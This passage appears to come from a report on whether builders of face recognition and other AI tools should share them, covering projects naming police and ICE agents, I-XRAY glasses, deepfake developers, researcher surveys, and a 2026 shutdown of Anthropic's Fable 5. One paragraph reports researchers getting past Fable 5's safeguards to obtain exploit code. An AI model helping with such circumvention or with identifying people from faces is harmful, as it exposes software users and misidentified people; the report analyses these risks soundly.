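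| Dominick Skinner, Netherlands, 2025 | A way of naming masked immigration agents | Agents' names, but not the tool | Public accountability | Criticism from both parties in Congress |

### Tools for naming police officers

Howell started work on his facial recognition tool in 2020, after Portland police leaders let officers tape over their names during protests. He had taught himself to code and used TensorFlow, a free Google toolkit for building AI models. "I'm not inventing anything new," he said in The New York Times' *Activists Turn Facial Recognition Tools Against the Police* (2020). He struggled to find good photographs. He took officers' names from city websites and looked for their faces in news stories and on social media, but the city refused to give him a full list of the force. Even with thousands of pictures, his tool could recognise only about 20 per cent of Portland's officers.

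McDonald, an artist, had a much better supply of photographs in Los Angeles five years later. His site compares an uploaded picture with over 9,000 official headshots obtained through public records requests, according to 404 Media's *‘FuckLAPD.com’ Lets Anyone Use Facial Recognition to Instantly Identify Cops*. That is more than the city's roughly 8,600 sworn officers, but TRT World's *Face to badge* (2025) notes that the collection includes retired officers, so some serving officers may be missing. The official headshots probably explain most of the difference between the two tools.

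Cirio, also an artist, published police officers' faces but no software for matching them. His press release, *Capture* (2020), describes using facial recognition to "profile" officers in 1,000 photographs of French protests. In *Paolo Cirio, on capturing the dangers of facial recognition technology* (Eichenberg, 2021), however, Cirio said the software only found and cropped the faces. It never compared them with one another. Visitors to his site could type in a name for each officer, which Cirio considered the most dangerous step, and nothing stopped them from typing a false one. *Interview with Paolo Cirio* (Yap and Cirio, 2021) describes the 4,000 officers as "identified by name", which is an overstatement, because the site relied on visitors to supply the names.

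Reference photographs can also pass from one project to another. In 2016 a Chicago group started OpenOversight, a database where people upload photographs of officers and match them to names or badge numbers. Its lead developer, Jennifer Helsby, told The New York Times that the group was careful about what it asked for, because it did not want people following officers "to playgrounds with their kids". Activists in Portland used the database's open-source software to start their own version, where Howell got some of his labelled pictures. The Chicago group could set limits only for its own site, so it could not control what a programmer in another city did with a copy.

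*In Hong Kong Protests, Faces Become Weapons* (Mozur, 2019), a New York Times report, says that police arrested Cheung in July 2019 on suspicion of "conspiring and abetting murder". They accused him of running a channel on the messaging service Telegram that published officers' personal details. Cheung denied running it and believed the police had really come for him because of his tool. He was out on bail and facing no charges when Mozur wrote. He said he had dropped the tool for lack of time, and PBS News Hour's *Biometric data becomes new weapon in Hong Kong protests* confirms that he never released it. The New York Times' later summary of the case implies that publicity led to his arrest and that the arrest ended the project. But the arrest may have had nothing to do with the end of the project, though it could easily discourage other builders.

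Keeping the tool private did not protect Hong Kong's officers from harassment. According to Mozur, police counted more than 800 incidents in which people harassed officers or their relatives after someone had posted their details online. The Telegram channel carried requests for information to its more than 50,000 subscribers, so it could collect names without face matching.

In Portland and France, legal worries changed what builders shared. A city lawyer told Howell that Portland's new ban on facial recognition would not apply to individuals, but he still feared that distributing his tool would be illegal. He kept using it privately and said it had helped a friend confirm an officer's identity. Cirio's exhibition was to show the photographs without names, according to Index on Censorship's *French exhibition on facial recognition cancelled over claims it violates police privacy* (2020).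 The interior minister threatened legal action anyway. The gallery withdrew the show because, its director said, being associated with the naming site risked prosecution. Cirio then took the site down, but he could not remove any copies of the faces that visitors had saved.

McDonald's site went furthest in making a tool available. He can take it offline, but its design prevents him from seeing what people do with it. Biometric Update's *Biometric tools shift from control to resistance* explains that a match brings up the officer's name, badge number and, if available, salary, with a link to any misconduct profile. The comparison happens on the visitor's device, which protects both a protester who doesn't want anyone to know which officer they are looking up and someone who wants to find an officer's home. McDonald told 404 Media that he had "no way of knowing" what visitors did, apart from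 a few who posted screenshots.

A gallery of faces also goes out of date as staff join and leave. McDonald launched an earlier site, ICEspy, in 2018 with photographs of US immigration staff from the networking site LinkedIn. Campus Reform's *Ex-NYU prof's website exposes ICE agents with facial recognition* reported that he asked for help updating the database when he restarted the site in 2025. The article's headline mentions a 700 per cent surge in assaults on officers. A general rise in assaults is not evidence that the site contributed to any of them, since officers were also making more arrests in public and facing more protests.

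### Masked faces and invented ones

Masks make face matching harder, so Skinner, an Irish activist in the Netherlands, uses an AI model to generate a picture of what a masked agent might look like without the mask. Volunteers then run the picture through PimEyes, a commercial face search engine, and look for matching profiles on social media. Ng reported in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* that Skinner and his volunteers had named at least 20 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents this way. Skinner said the method works if at least 35 per cent of the face is visible.

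He also said that about 60 per cent of the results are wrong, so volunteers check each match by another method before publishing a name. The number of innocent people named depends on that check. For example, if the volunteers approved all 40 correct matches from 100 searches and caught nine out of ten of the 60 wrong ones, they would publish 46 names, of which 6, or about one in eight, would be wrong. Nobody outside the group knows how accurate the check actually is, and ICE did not comment on the accuracy of the names.

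The errors are hard to avoid because part of the face is missing from the picture. Many mouths and chins can go with the same eyes, and the model fills the gap with something plausible. The search engine then processes the invented chin as if it had been photographed. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this "a rather unreliable application of the technology". Ng cites a 2019 Georgetown University study which found that some American police departments had similarly run edited photographs and artists' sketches through face recognition.

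Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that AI enhancement can produce a clear face that is useless for identification. A volunteer comparing a sharp enhanced picture with a sharp profile photograph may feel more confident than the evidence justifies.

Farid was commenting on a case from January 2026, when a masked ICE agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. People on the social network X asked Grok, a hosted chatbot, to remove the mask from a frame of video. The resulting face spread online with a man's name, and angry strangers targeted at least two men with that name, a newspaper publisher in Minnesota and a gun shop owner in Missouri. News organisations identified the agent as somebody else.

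The gun shop owner told Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, that he had never been to Minnesota. He lost his personal Facebook account over this. Tuquero notes that the owner resembled the man in the generated pictures, which may have made the false name more convincing. Nobody has established where the name came from, so it may not have come from a face search. The case still shows what can happen without the checking that Skinner describes. It involved no home-built system. Grok carried out the requests, though its provider could have refused them.

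Andrew Maximov, a technologist from Belarus, used a different method in a 2020 video that drew more than a million views. In his simulation, software matched masked police officers to photographs on social media, then merged the two images. If a match is wrong, the merged image shows the face of a real person who is not the officer. Merging also makes the match look much more certain without adding any evidence for it. The New York Times could not tell whether the matches were accurate.

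Who is harmed by a wrong match depends on which photos are searched. When someone uploads a picture of a Los Angeles officer to McDonald's site, a wrong match names another officer, perhaps a retired one. PimEyes searches pictures from across the internet, so a wrong match can name anybody. This is a large part of why Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* opposed Skinner's method, though it also argued that officers should never wear masks on duty. It predicted that the method would hurt innocent people and encourage laws that let only the government use the technology.

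Skinner has kept the tool restricted. He would not tell Ng which model it uses, and a partner organisation runs it for him, according to Manríquez (2026), in *Reverse Palantir*. He publishes the names it helps to find without addresses or contact details, but admits that someone could find those details from a name. Withholding the software therefore does nothing to protect the listed agents from harassment, though it makes it harder for others to use the same method on people who are not agents.

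Face reconstruction also seems to have supplied only a small share of the names. Skinner's site had already published more than 100 when he told Ng about the 20. By January 2026 it had about 2,000, with help from hotel staff who sent in guest lists and baristas who photographed the names on coffee cups. Then a Department of Homeland Security employee with access to staff records gave Skinner the details of roughly 4,500 more people, over 200 times as many as the AI method was known to have produced.

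### I-XRAY and the people who rebuilt it

In 2024 two Harvard students, Nguyen and Ardayfio, showed that smart glasses could be used to find a stranger's name and often their home address. A camera in the glasses sent video to a computer, which detected faces and ran them through PimEyes, a face search engine. A language model picked out a likely name from the resulting web pages, and the system looked it up in public databases. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reported that the students tested the system on people who did not know about it. The glasses cost about $300 and the face search $30 a month, according to Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future*.

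Unlike Howell, I-XRAY's builders did not have to collect any photographs, because a company had already done so and sold access to people with no connection to the police. I-XRAY therefore depended on hosted services, which can refuse customers. PimEyes has blocked users in 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, because it worried that governments would use it against dissidents. But these blocks do not stop stalkers in countries where the service is available.

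The students told Henkel and Kremer (*Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*) that they wrote the code in four days and then took a month to decide whether to post their video. They withheld the code and instead published *I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024), a short document that outlines the five technologies involved and explains how to ask face search engines and people-search sites to remove one's details. Notebookcheck reported that researchers could request the technical specifics, which would be a form of gated access.

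The builders released the idea and a list of parts but withheld the program that joined them. Withholding it probably did little to slow a good programmer, who no longer had to work out which parts to use and could write the missing code in a few days.

Ardayfio defended the video by saying he thought that the people who would misuse such technology were fewer, by several orders of magnitude, than those who had now learned that it existed. This is very likely true, but it doesn't show that the video did more good than harm. If each of the 20 million views came from a different person and only one viewer in 100,000 was a potential stalker, the video would have reached 200 potential stalkers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of them used what they had learned and how many other viewers protected themselves, since those who did nothing are no safer than before.

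The removal advice gives defenders something to act on, which is unusual for face matching, but its value is limited. Privacy experts told Henkel and Kremer they doubted anyone could disappear completely from face search engines. The students insisted that people could, but conceded that new engines might appear that don't allow removal. Removal also doesn't help against a former partner who already has photographs.

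Other people built similar glasses. In late 2025 the Dutch journalist Alexander Klöpping appeared on television wearing a pair that identified strangers in the street (Woodward, 2025, *AI glasses spark “RIP privacy” alarm in the Netherlands*). In 2026 a security worker, Alienfader, made another pair in a couple of days with a few hundred lines of code. Alienfader wrote in *I built a facial recognition PoC on consumer AR glasses* that there had been "nothing clever" about it, since every part was already on sale. Alienfader tested the glasses only on themselves and consenting friends, and withheld the code. Alienfader was also more cautious than the Harvard students in not naming the glasses or the search service.

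These projects show that keeping the code secret did not keep the capability rare among skilled people, although they do not establish that the I-XRAY video caused the later versions. Alienfader wanted to test people's reassurances about privacy and might have done so without the video. An open-source project for recognising faces through glasses was also already online. It is a weaker substitute because its users would have to supply their own gallery of faces, whereas I-XRAY could search for almost anyone with pictures on the web.

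Withholding may still have protected people from misusers who could not program. If the students had released an easy installer, their audience of millions would have known where to get it. How long that protection lasts depends partly on large companies. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported in 2026 that Meta had put an inactive feature for recognising people into an app on millions of phones, while publicly saying it was still considering face recognition. If Meta switches on such a feature, far more people will have face recognition in their glasses than if a student project had released it. Meta could then set and enforce limits on whom the glasses identify.

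### Replacing one part of a design

Crose, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, began Nemesis after a white supremacist drove into a crowd in Charlottesville in 2017 and killed a woman. The system searches pictures for symbols that white nationalists use to recognise one another. Crose told Byline (2017) that it was "mostly recycled code from YouTube". The people who posted those tutorials had presumably never thought about extremist symbols. Given her background, Crose could probably have built the system without the tutorials, so this case is better evidence that instructions save experts time than that they help new people become builders.

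Crose needed thousands of example pictures to train Nemesis. Vice's *This Ex-NSA Hacker Is Building an AI to Find Hate Symbols* explained that a person also had to choose them carefully so that the system would not flag a Hindu swastika. Soon after the system started working, Crose realised that it was close to being able to identify particular people. In The Parallax's *Looking beyond the surveillance state*, she imagined people with bad intentions using similar technology to track their neighbours' movements. Somebody else could train the system on pictures of a person instead of a symbol without changing most of the program, and Crose's care in choosing examples would then no longer be a safeguard.

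In January 2025 a video spread of a motorised rifle that aimed and fired when its maker, an engineer known as sts_3d, spoke to it. The rifle relied on a hosted OpenAI model to interpret the spoken commands, and OpenAI could withdraw access to that model. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, Tangermann reports that OpenAI said it had identified a breach of its rules against developing weapons and told the engineer to stop before Tangermann contacted the company.

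When OpenAI cut off an engineer's access to its model, his sentry gun lost its voice control, but he still had the motorised gun. *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI* points out that he had shown a working motorised mount by November 2024, before linking it to OpenAI's model, and compares the model to an elaborate voice-activated remote control. The videos showed only blanks and simulated lasers.

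OpenAI could not even have cut off the engineer's access if the turret had run on a local model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* notes that many open-source models could do the same job. Their developers could forbid use in weapons in the licence, but would have to learn of a breach from somebody else and then go to court. Only the police or a court could have stopped the engineer directly, and they could also have acted against a gun without AI.

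It is also unclear how well OpenAI's own monitoring worked. The company called its action proactive, but Gizmodo reports that OpenAI had viewed the video, which was already popular. If the video alerted OpenAI, the case provides little evidence about whether the company would have noticed a hosted model controlling a gun that nobody had filmed.

### The designs nobody heard of

Reporters could write about these builders because nearly all of them wanted or accepted attention. Cheung posted a video, Howell spoke at a council meeting, and Cirio sent out a press release. A man who builds a camera to watch for his former partner has good reason to keep quiet. The known cases therefore include many activists, artists and students, and hardly anyone who meant to harm a private person. They are not good evidence that most builders have political aims.

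Databases of AI incidents have the same bias when they rely on news reports. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists I-XRAY, under the title *Harvard Students Demonstrate Privacy Risks of AI-Powered Smart Glasses* (2024), as a real use of face recognition to identify people without consent. That is reasonable, since the students tried it on strangers. But a stalker who used similar glasses unnoticed for a year would do far more harm and have no entry.

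The known cases also leave out anyone who may have built a tool like Howell's, decided not to share it and told nobody. Without such cases, we cannot tell how often builders withhold their designs, or whether misuse is rarer when they do. Even in the known cases, most accounts of the outcome come from the builders themselves. Howell gave no details of the officer his friend identified. The 50,000 visits to McDonald's site could include thousands of searches by people with a complaint about an officer, or could come mostly from curious readers who had seen the site in the news.

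There is some evidence of the misuse these builders worried about, but it comes from a finished product. Henkel and Kremer mention reports that people have used PimEyes to stalk women and girls. Those people did not need a guide and only had to upload a photograph, because a company had already assembled the gallery and the matching software.

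## What developers and researchers say about their responsibility

Most of the builders who withheld their tools had one sensitive use in mind, such as naming police officers. Developers of general software and models have to think about many possible uses, and they often publish anyway. Several teams have interviewed these developers about their reasons.

### Why a deepfake project did not restrict its software

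Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed 11 programmers, moderators and users from an open-source project that makes deepfake software. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe. The researchers chose the project because it had taken a public stand on ethics, so its members had probably thought about misuse more than most developers. The members also had reason to present the project well, and what they said in interviews may differ from what they do.

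A central reason the project's developers did not restrict the software was the freedom to run code for any purpose. The Free Software movement, which campaigns for users' control over their programs, calls this "Freedom 0", the first of its four freedoms. The project granted this freedom through the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use the program and requires people who publish a modified version to grant others the same freedom. One leader said the project could do nothing about how people used its software, and another member said the licence could not be taken back.

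One of the project's current leaders complained of having no control. That is largely true, since changing the licence would need the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But the current leaders had applied the licence themselves, and this one had helped to choose it. Developers usually choose a licence before they know how people will use their work. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out that people who release AI models find it difficult to predict every kind of misuse.

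Some members thought only the user was to blame for misuse. They compared the software to paint or Photoshop, whose makers nobody blames for an offensive picture. One conceded that face swapping has more potential to harm people than Photoshop does.

Members also believed that deepfakes would spread with or without them. An anonymous Reddit user had posted the original face-swapping program, and rival projects already existed. One leader thought somebody had probably used the software to try to influence an election, but said that anyone who did would otherwise have used another program.

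The leaders discussed a filter to block pornography and a watermark to mark videos as fake. They decided against both because anybody could edit the code to remove them. One leader also feared that other people would develop a separate copy of the code, called a fork, without the filter. Users would move to the fork, whose community might have no rules against abuse, so adding a filter would be "shooting yourself in the foot". Other members objected on principle to forcing restrictions onto users' computers.

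### What the project did about misuse

The leaders relied on persuasion and on choosing whom to help. They stated publicly that the software was for ethical uses only. They refused technical support to people making pornographic deepfakes and banned some who asked for it. One leader did not object to pornography itself but supported a blanket rule because he could not tell whether the person in a video was a user's consenting wife or a neighbour's child.

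Refusing support affects only misusers who ask for help and admit what they are doing. The project's leaders could not see most misuse, but crash reports, which help programmers fix faults, occasionally revealed that a user was making pornography. One leader said he tried not to read those details because he needed the reports to improve the software. The project could have banned these users but chose not to.

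Pressure from large companies also changed what the leaders did. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put its page behind a login, and the chat service Discord had banned some members. One leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions, and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift the login requirement.

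These steps made the project look more respectable, but it is unclear whether they reduced misuse, because Widder and colleagues had no counts of abusive videos from before and after. The pressure seems to have been uneven. The leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website and had apparently faced no similar restrictions.

### Whether restrictions would have been futile

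Some of the members' reasons are hard to reconcile. If the software is only a neutral tool, its design should have little effect on how much harm people do with it. Yet some members said that making a convincing deepfake was hard enough to keep out people with bad intentions. Others were proud of making the technology accessible to everybody, and the leaders were trying to make the results more realistic. If the difficulty does protect victims, both efforts make them less safe.

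The fear of a fork is also hard to reconcile with the belief that misusers have plenty of alternatives. If they can easily switch to a rival program, driving them away with a filter does little extra damage. The moderators already had little influence over misusers who kept quiet. A more serious worry is that the filter would block harmless videos by mistake. Ordinary users might then move to the unfiltered copy, and its developers would gain their help and bug reports.

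The project's members predicted that a filter would fail, but they never tried one. One member disagreed. He thought a restriction would stop many of the people who wanted to make abusive pornography, because they cared about the result and not about how the program worked. He did not think it would stop very good programmers.

Suppose 100 people want to misuse the software and only 10 of them can remove the filter. The filter stops the other 90 until one of the 10 publishes an unfiltered copy. After that, the filter stops only those who cannot find the copy or get it to work. The value of the filter therefore depends on how soon someone publishes an unfiltered copy and how easy that copy is to install.

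Copies of a popular program may appear quickly, as altered copies of GLM-5.3 did. But a copy that is awkward to install might attract few users, since the application builders in the 10a Labs study strongly preferred convenience.

Restrictive licences are also untested. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reports that no model creator was known to have gone to court to enforce rules on responsible use, even where there was clear evidence of misuse. Unenforced rules probably deter few people, but the lack of court cases does not show that a court would refuse to enforce them.

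Some developers do choose such licences. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024) includes interviews with four AI researchers and software developers who had adopted them. They wanted to release their work openly but worried about how people would use it. Their example shows that developers can value openness without accepting Freedom 0, though interviews with four people who had already chosen these licences cannot establish how many others would.

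### Creators who want more control over their models

Many creators of image models would like more control over what users do. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who adapt existing image models and share the results, 17 of them as a hobby. The participants commented on a platform's safety rules and on designs for tools that record where a model came from.

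All 19 participants recognised that some models cause serious harm, such as those that produce sexual images of children. Twelve wanted platforms to act firmly against harmful models, while the other seven had reservations about strict rules. They could not be sure that their own models were safe, because they had built them on other people's work and users could combine them with other models. Participants also found the rules too vague to apply.

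Creators may support a rule less when it affects their own work. One participant made comic pictures of footballers from photographs of real players. He said restrictions made sense for protecting children and preventing hate speech, but he considered a ban on depicting real people too restrictive. Another said that "ethics are boring" and that audiences wanted offensive images.

The creators also saw benefits for themselves in attribution tools, which are meant to tell people who made a model and what went into it. Eight hoped the tools would help them control how people used their models or protect them from blame. Others thought a visible mark on each image could work like a logo and bring them more users. One had found pornographic images made with his model against his wishes. A mark might have helped him trace the images but would not have prevented them. Kang and colleagues warn that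 creators who use attribution to promote themselves may leave out awkward facts, such as where they got their training images.

Private communities often influenced creators more than platform policies did. These communities had penalties for copying another member's model, but did not strictly enforce rules against explicit harm unless it affected a member. Six participants shared models only with small groups they trusted. This informal gated access shows that hobbyists can restrict a release when they want to. However, they mainly trusted the other members not to harm them or copy their work, and those members might still harm outsiders.

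The findings may not apply to creators in other countries or to people who make other kinds of models. In pilot interviews, Kang and colleagues saw signs that participants were trying to sound responsible, and changed their questions to reduce this. The creators may still be less careful in practice than they described.

### Leaving misuse for somebody else to foresee

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe who had written model documentation for open platforms. The developers were often unsure who should document a model's risks. Some expected the company that made the original model to do it, and others expected whoever deployed the adapted version to do it. If both of those parties expect the developer who adapted the model to do it, the risks will go undocumented.

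Developers also had little incentive to write about risks. Two had put effort into the sections on ethics or limitations, but users showed almost no interest in them. Another asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. All of these developers had experience documenting models, so they may well be more conscientious than average.

When developers write about misuse, they are usually brief, according to *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024). For example, the creators of one text-moderation model advised users to follow the relevant laws without naming them. Such advice might remind a careful user to check the law, but it is unlikely to deter someone who already intends to break it.

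University researchers gave different reasons for leaving the problem to others. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 20 computer scientists, from doctoral students to full professors, at 10 North American institutions. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of research, which include accidental side effects as well as misuse. None did so routinely before problems arose, although 18 had already seen their own work have unintended consequences.

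Some developers and researchers expected policymakers or colleagues to think about harm. Others relied on university ethics boards, but these exist to protect people who take part in experiments, and US rules bar them from considering the wider effects on society. Several thought research with good aims needed less scrutiny, or that their own work was too obscure to matter. One language researcher saw little reason to act because they doubted that anyone wanting to produce fake news on a large scale would have used their model. The deepfake developers also saw little reason to act, because they thought the technology was too powerful to stop.

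Some of these consequences were not hard to foresee. One participant had worked on computer vision research that made it "easier for the NSA" to spy on people. The participant may not have wanted that result, but said it was more or less why the agency had funded the research.

Participants also said they had little time to think about harm, because universities reward frequent publication, and no established method for doing so. A supervisor's experience could help. One doctoral student's supervisor had rejected an idea because it could be used to cause harm. Do and colleagues spoke only to people in applied research, who are probably better placed than theorists to see how others might use their work. Someone who writes a build guide is even better placed, because the guide describes a finished product. If that product is a camera that names people, for example, no one needs special training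 to see how a stalker could use it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys cover far more people than these interviews but give less insight into their reasons. In September and October 2019, 524 researchers with papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences answered questions about AI governance and publication. They supported sharing methods, code, data and trained models, and also favoured reviewing research for possible harm before publication. These positions are compatible because a review can end in full publication. But they answered years before an ordinary laptop could run a capable chat assistant, so their support for sharing trained models may not extend to the models of 2026.

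*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger survey that followed in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of those invited. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. More than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are a poor guide to opinion inside companies.

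When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, the most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent) and other misuse (9.9 per cent). Two thirds thought that the creators of an AI system should bear responsibility for its effects on the world. Most also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, a term the survey did not define.

If both results cover the same respondents, at least one in six must have held both views. Holding both is consistent if creators are responsible for testing a model and warning people about its dangers, but harder to defend if they must answer for everything strangers do with a model they cannot take back. Respondents may also have been thinking of large companies when they agreed that creators should be responsible, and might have been more lenient towards a hobbyist.

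*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) proposes a narrower responsibility, under which developers of open-source models would not be liable for improper or illegal use as long as the models, as developed, did not encourage it. If the same standard applied to build guides, someone who wrote a guide to a camera that detects people would be unlikely to be liable, while someone who advertised a camera for following a former partner would clearly fail the standard. A guide to face matching would probably pass if it encouraged no particular use, although a stalker could follow it just as easily as a guide that advertised stalking.

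## Access and resistance, and how they are weighed against misuse

The developers in these interviews mostly defended openness as a principle, or as something they could no longer undo. Human rights groups make a more practical case. They want people whose governments monitor their messages and cut off the internet to have AI that no company or government can watch or switch off, and few of those people could set it up without instructions.

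The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) promotes such instructions. In a training video that HRF (2026) featured in its January newsletter, Justin Moon, technical lead of its AI programme, teaches an exiled Burmese activist, Win Ko Ko Aung, to run a chat model on a personal computer. Moon says that running the model locally protects activists from government surveillance and lets them keep using it when a government restricts the internet.

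### What activists gain

HRF warns that authoritarian governments may make legal requests for the prompts that hosted providers store, and it advises dissidents who use hosted services not to type anything they wouldn't want to see in a newspaper. With a local system, no provider has the prompts to hand over. This privacy also matters to people with no political enemies, such as an employee who wants to understand a contract before a dispute with the company.

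Dissidents can get some of this privacy in other ways. HRF also recommends proxies, which mix many users' questions together so that the AI company cannot easily trace a question to a person, and hosted services that encrypt conversations. Either can give access to models too large to run on a laptop, but users need an internet connection and have to trust whoever designed the service.

Governments sometimes shut down the internet, as Uganda's did on the eve of the election of 15 January 2026 and Iran's did during protests the same month. HRF reports that hundreds of thousands of Ugandans installed Bitchat, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth, after an opposition leader recommended it. Bitchat is not an AI system, so its popularity is evidence of demand for offline tools in general, and HRF gives no comparable figures for local models. People could use a local model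 to translate documents during a shutdown if they had downloaded it beforehand. Google's TranslateGemma models, for example, cover 55 languages. But a local model would not have that day's news.

Openness also lets outsiders scrutinise powerful institutions, including AI companies. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from an official advisory body, warns that a turn against open-source AI would make independent audits harder. Researchers who have a model's weights can test it without its developer's permission. The council also wants researchers to have access to training data, which developers often withhold even when they release the weights.

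People also learn by building. Micah White, a co-creator of the Occupy Wall Street protests who now publishes as Micah Bornfree, started in 2023 with a custom prompt for OpenAI's hosted models. He explains in *On the Coming Wave of Activist AIs* that he later trained a small model on thousands of activist pamphlets and about 9,000 conversations. The result is Outcry, an assistant for activists that runs entirely on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. A web version, which he recommends to people who want better answers and care less about privacy, still relies on OpenAI.

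White also wanted an assistant that refused fewer requests. He had asked ChatGPT how to persuade an apathetic 20-year-old from a Republican family to vote Democrat, and it refused to write persuasion aimed at a specific person. Canvassers do this every day, so White's complaint is reasonable, but a propagandist could ask the same question about thousands of voters. White says he made Outcry's answers more radical without making the model more likely to help with things like bombs, but he gave no test results in the talk.

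Gizmodo's *Occupy Wall Street Co-Founder Built an AI App to Help Activists* concluded that the app, a 3-gigabyte download, could be really valuable to beginners, but that most of its advice was general, partly because an offline model cannot look up local groups. White, the app's creator, accepts that a local model is less intelligent than a commercial one, but thinks the way he trained his makes up for this on questions about activism.

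Bornfree also claims in *The Coordination Problem* that no authority can switch off the devices Outcry runs on. This is largely true of copies already on people's phones, but new users get the app from the App Store, and Apple could remove it.

For more demanding work, activists still often choose hosted models. HRF's first hackathon paired eight dissidents with software developers, and most teams built their tools in 28 hours with Claude Code, a hosted programming assistant from Anthropic. The same month, Anthropic stopped other companies' programs from using Claude Code subscriptions, which had powered the open-source assistant OpenCode. HRF considers this a sign that open-source tools are resilient, because OpenCode's users could switch, but the replacement it describes came from OpenAI, another hosted provider.

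### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two hosted versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

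Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), published the same evening, called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the technique added very little risk, and the order took away an ability that people could still get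 elsewhere.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. There were more than 100 of them, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after customers had been without it for almost three weeks. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

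The episode shows that a government can make a hosted model unavailable worldwide within hours, and that the provider may be unable to maintain access even for customers the order does not target. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), European politicians described it as a warning about their dependence on American technology. The reaction lasted, and in October Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the shutdown had increased Europe's desire for its own AI.

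The loss of access to Fable 5 is weaker evidence that ordinary users need local systems. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working, so most people could switch to another hosted model the same day. A model running on a laptop also could not have replaced Fable 5 for its most demanding uses. The French council mentions two older cases that are closer to what a dissident might fear. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions. These cut-offs applied to one country and one person, so those affected could not simply wait for the service to return for everybody.

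A firm that changes AI suppliers may still be vulnerable to a government shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reported that, according to Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-US companies that offered open-weight models. Such a contract protects a firm from another shutdown only if the firm runs the model itself. If the foreign company runs it, a different government can interrupt the service.

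Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan she doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race with the United States. She and other experts wanted Europe to concentrate on smaller, more efficient models, which would also suit local use. The French council still wants Europe to develop frontier models, partly because it sees the loss of a leading cybersecurity model as a serious weakness. The two positions are compatible if small models are good enough for hospitals and offices but not for people defending computer networks.

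Critics of openness can instead point out that the model could be recalled in June. No order could have recalled an open-weight Fable 5, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Being unable to recall it would have done little harm if the flaw in its safeguards was as minor as Anthropic maintains, but the next flaw may be serious. A government would then need the same power that alarmed European politicians, and Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

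### What a local system leaves on its owner's computer

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get past the safeguards. This helps it catch misuse but also creates a store of prompts that may worry a dissident, even one who trusts the company. A local system avoids that store but may create another on the user's disk.

To find out what such systems leave on disk, Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, set up clean Windows and Linux machines with three popular programs for running chat models. Murtuza entered a fixed set of ten prompts and shut each machine down normally, copying its disk before and after, then searched the second copy.

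| Program | What Murtuza recovered from the disk |
|---|---|
| LM Studio, a desktop program with a chat window | All ten prompts and all the answers, with times and the name of the model |
| Ollama, used by typing commands | All ten prompts, but not the answers |
| llama.cpp, a more technical program | All the prompts or none, depending on how the user ran it |

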